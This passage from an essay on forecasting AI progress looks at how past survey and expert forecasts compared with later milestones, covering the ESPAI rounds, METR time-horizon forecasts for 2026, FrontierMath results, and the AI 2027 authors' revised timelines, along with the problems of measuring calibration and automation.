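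| All waits 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The original forecasts score best by either method, but the straight-line scores are close together, and 32 related tasks are a small sample. (Levermore's summary gives 0.26 for the longer waits, but his detailed results give 0.27.) The scores also depend on Levermore's judgments. Two days after publishing, he changed his verdict on two tasks, and the survey's score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

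Respondents were better at predicting the overall pace than at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that succeeded, would have matched their score of 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. When Levermore randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. That shuffle was unlucky, but even the average over all possible shuffles, about 0.27, is worse than 0.21, which suggests that the respondents had some idea of the order.

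The errors in the forecasts largely cancelled out. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, respondents gave AI even odds of writing good Python code by 2026, but he judged that it could already do so in 2023. He also judged that AI still couldn't win at the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had given it even odds of doing by 2020.

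The exercise barely tested the intervals, because for 27 of the 32 tasks he scored the survey between the 10% and 90% dates. The narrowest interval, for Angry Birds, ran from two to six years after the survey. It was about to end without AI having achieved the task, so the respondents' confidence looks misplaced. Four more tasks that AI hadn't achieved, including laundry and StarCraft, had 90% dates in 2026, so scoring the survey again now would be a much stronger test of the intervals.

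Scoring the forecasts would also mean choosing whose answers to use. By the medians that Levermore used, 28 of the tasks had at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* counts only 20, probably because it combines the answers differently and includes the fixed-years group. For composing a top-forty song, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave a 50% chance within ten years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave 27.5%. The 2023 survey will soon provide another check, because Grace and colleagues report that its respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance by 2028.

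### Forecasts for 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR's benchmark would show by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

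In 18 days, the record had made most of the increase that experts expected over eight months. At a doubling time of four months, it would reach the experts' median of 3.4 hours about two weeks later. The question doesn't close until 31 December 2026, but that median will almost certainly prove too low. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by then implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than its estimates for recent years.

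A single outcome above the median can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, since half of all outcomes should be above it. But the experts' longer forecast also looks slow. They gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even if the record doubled only every 196 days, METR's slowest doubling time, it would rise from the Mythos result to eight hours around the end of January 2027. For both of the experts' medians to come true, progress after 2026 would have to slow to roughly one doubling every three years.

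AI also seems to have improved at mathematics faster than the panel expected. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth tier, which is harder. The panel's forecast covered only the first three tiers, but this result makes 75% by 2030 look much too low.

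These misses shouldn't count as two separate failures, because if AI in general improves faster than forecasters expect, their forecasts will be too slow on many questions at once. A hundred questions about AI in 2026 are therefore a much weaker test of calibration than a hundred unrelated ones.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

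That error is small in months, but it means the wait could be three times as long as predicted. The same proportional error in a ten-year forecast would be up to 20 years. Forecasters who habitually predict rapid progress also look more accurate during a period of rapid progress. Shortening all the survey's predicted waits would have worsened its score between 2016 and 2023.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a longer record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 resolved questions with numbers or dates as answers. The forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines, which is encouraging, but those baselines are easy to beat. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts it needs to check calibration.

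### What revisions reveal

While a milestone is still in the future, its forecasts can at least be compared with later ones. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth ESPAI in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new dates, which appear here beside those from earlier rounds:

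| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first 2022 figure comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Grace and colleagues describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast, which implies a 2022 figure of 2060. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every round. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier over the next two rounds.

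A revision that stays inside the old interval doesn't refute the old forecast. Interpolating on Adamczewski's version of the 2023 average curve gives about a 41% chance of HLMI by 2042, so moving the median to 2042 required raising that probability by only nine percentage points. The FAOL curve is much flatter, so a change of about eight points was enough to move the FAOL date by 18 years.

Several moves in the same direction are more informative because of a rule that any consistent set of beliefs has to follow:

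today's probability = the average of the probabilities you might give tomorrow

If a forecaster expects that next year she will assign a higher probability to HLMI by 2040, she should raise her probability now. Her revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and a long run of them in one direction suggests she is reacting too slowly to evidence.

The rule applies to probabilities, not to medians, which move later as time passes without HLMI. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Once that year had passed without it, someone who had learned nothing else should have moved the median to the date by which HLMI originally had a 55% chance of arriving. The survey's dates have moved earlier despite this effect.

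Still, three moves in one direction aren't strong evidence that forecasters react slowly. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The largest came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and even a well-calibrated forecaster can have one big surprise. The survey population also changed, from authors at two venues in 2016 to authors at six in 2024. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies.

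Asking the same people again avoids this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-questioned a small group from the 2016 round. Their combined median for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change wasn't statistically significant. Several of the survey's forecasts for near-term milestones moved earlier, so expecting those milestones sooner doesn't necessarily mean expecting HLMI sooner.

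The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answers by no more than one point. Larger changes partly offset each other in the average, since 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

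Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. It does, but these methods aren't fully independent, because the forecasters see the same new AI models and read one another's forecasts, so they can make the same mistake.

### AI 2027 and its authors

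The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled automated research and less because of new data.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He based the lower requirement on his own judgment of how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

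In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast 2027 as the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. This was a large change even for Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group but had previously given that milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029.

For Lifland, this was a much bigger change of mind than the five-year shift in the ESPAI. His December 2025 forecast implied roughly a 14% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027. A superhuman AI researcher can also automate coding, so that chance must now be above 50%. The new date is still inside his old 10%-to-90% interval. But to justify the change, the evidence since December has to be at least six times as likely if coding is automated by the end of 2027 as if it isn't.

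Much of that evidence is METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. With 80% of that due to AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. The lower figure is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would hardly justify a large revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

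The group has also graded *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65%, AI progress falls about four months further behind the scenario every year, and at 75%, three months. But Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026 that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These results are compatible because the grade combines many predictions and the November figure covers only one. If AI is speeding up research earlier than the scenario assumed, capabilities that lagged in 2025 could catch up.

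A grade like this measures an error in speed, not calibration, because a scenario describes one path and has no interval. The authors also assigned the grade themselves. Their repeated revisions are better evidence about how wide the intervals should be. Their medians moved by years within months, so a narrow interval around any of them would have been overconfident. No revision so far has contradicted Lifland's interval, but it spanned nearly six decades and was hard to contradict.

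### Why the 2018 forecast is hard to score

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a median forecast that AI could feasibly automate 60% of paid human tasks by 2028. That date is close, but there is no agreed list of those tasks. Scorers would also have to decide whether to weight tasks by hours or wages, and how good and how cheap the AI has to be. The respondents disagreed about how much AI could automate in 2018, and no measurement could show who was right.

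Whether the forecast has come true depends heavily on how automation is defined. If saving a worker 10% of the time on a task counts, the 63% of catalogued tasks that Mertens and colleagues identified would mean it already has. If the AI's answer must also be usable without edits, the share falls to roughly 44%, because the best models succeeded about 70% of the time in 2025. Acemoglu's estimate of what firms could profitably automate within ten years is only 4.6%.

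Murphy and colleagues ask about quantities that somebody already measures, such as the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. The median expert expects 18% by 2030. But even the current share is uncertain. The survey gave respondents a figure of 2%, and a later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.
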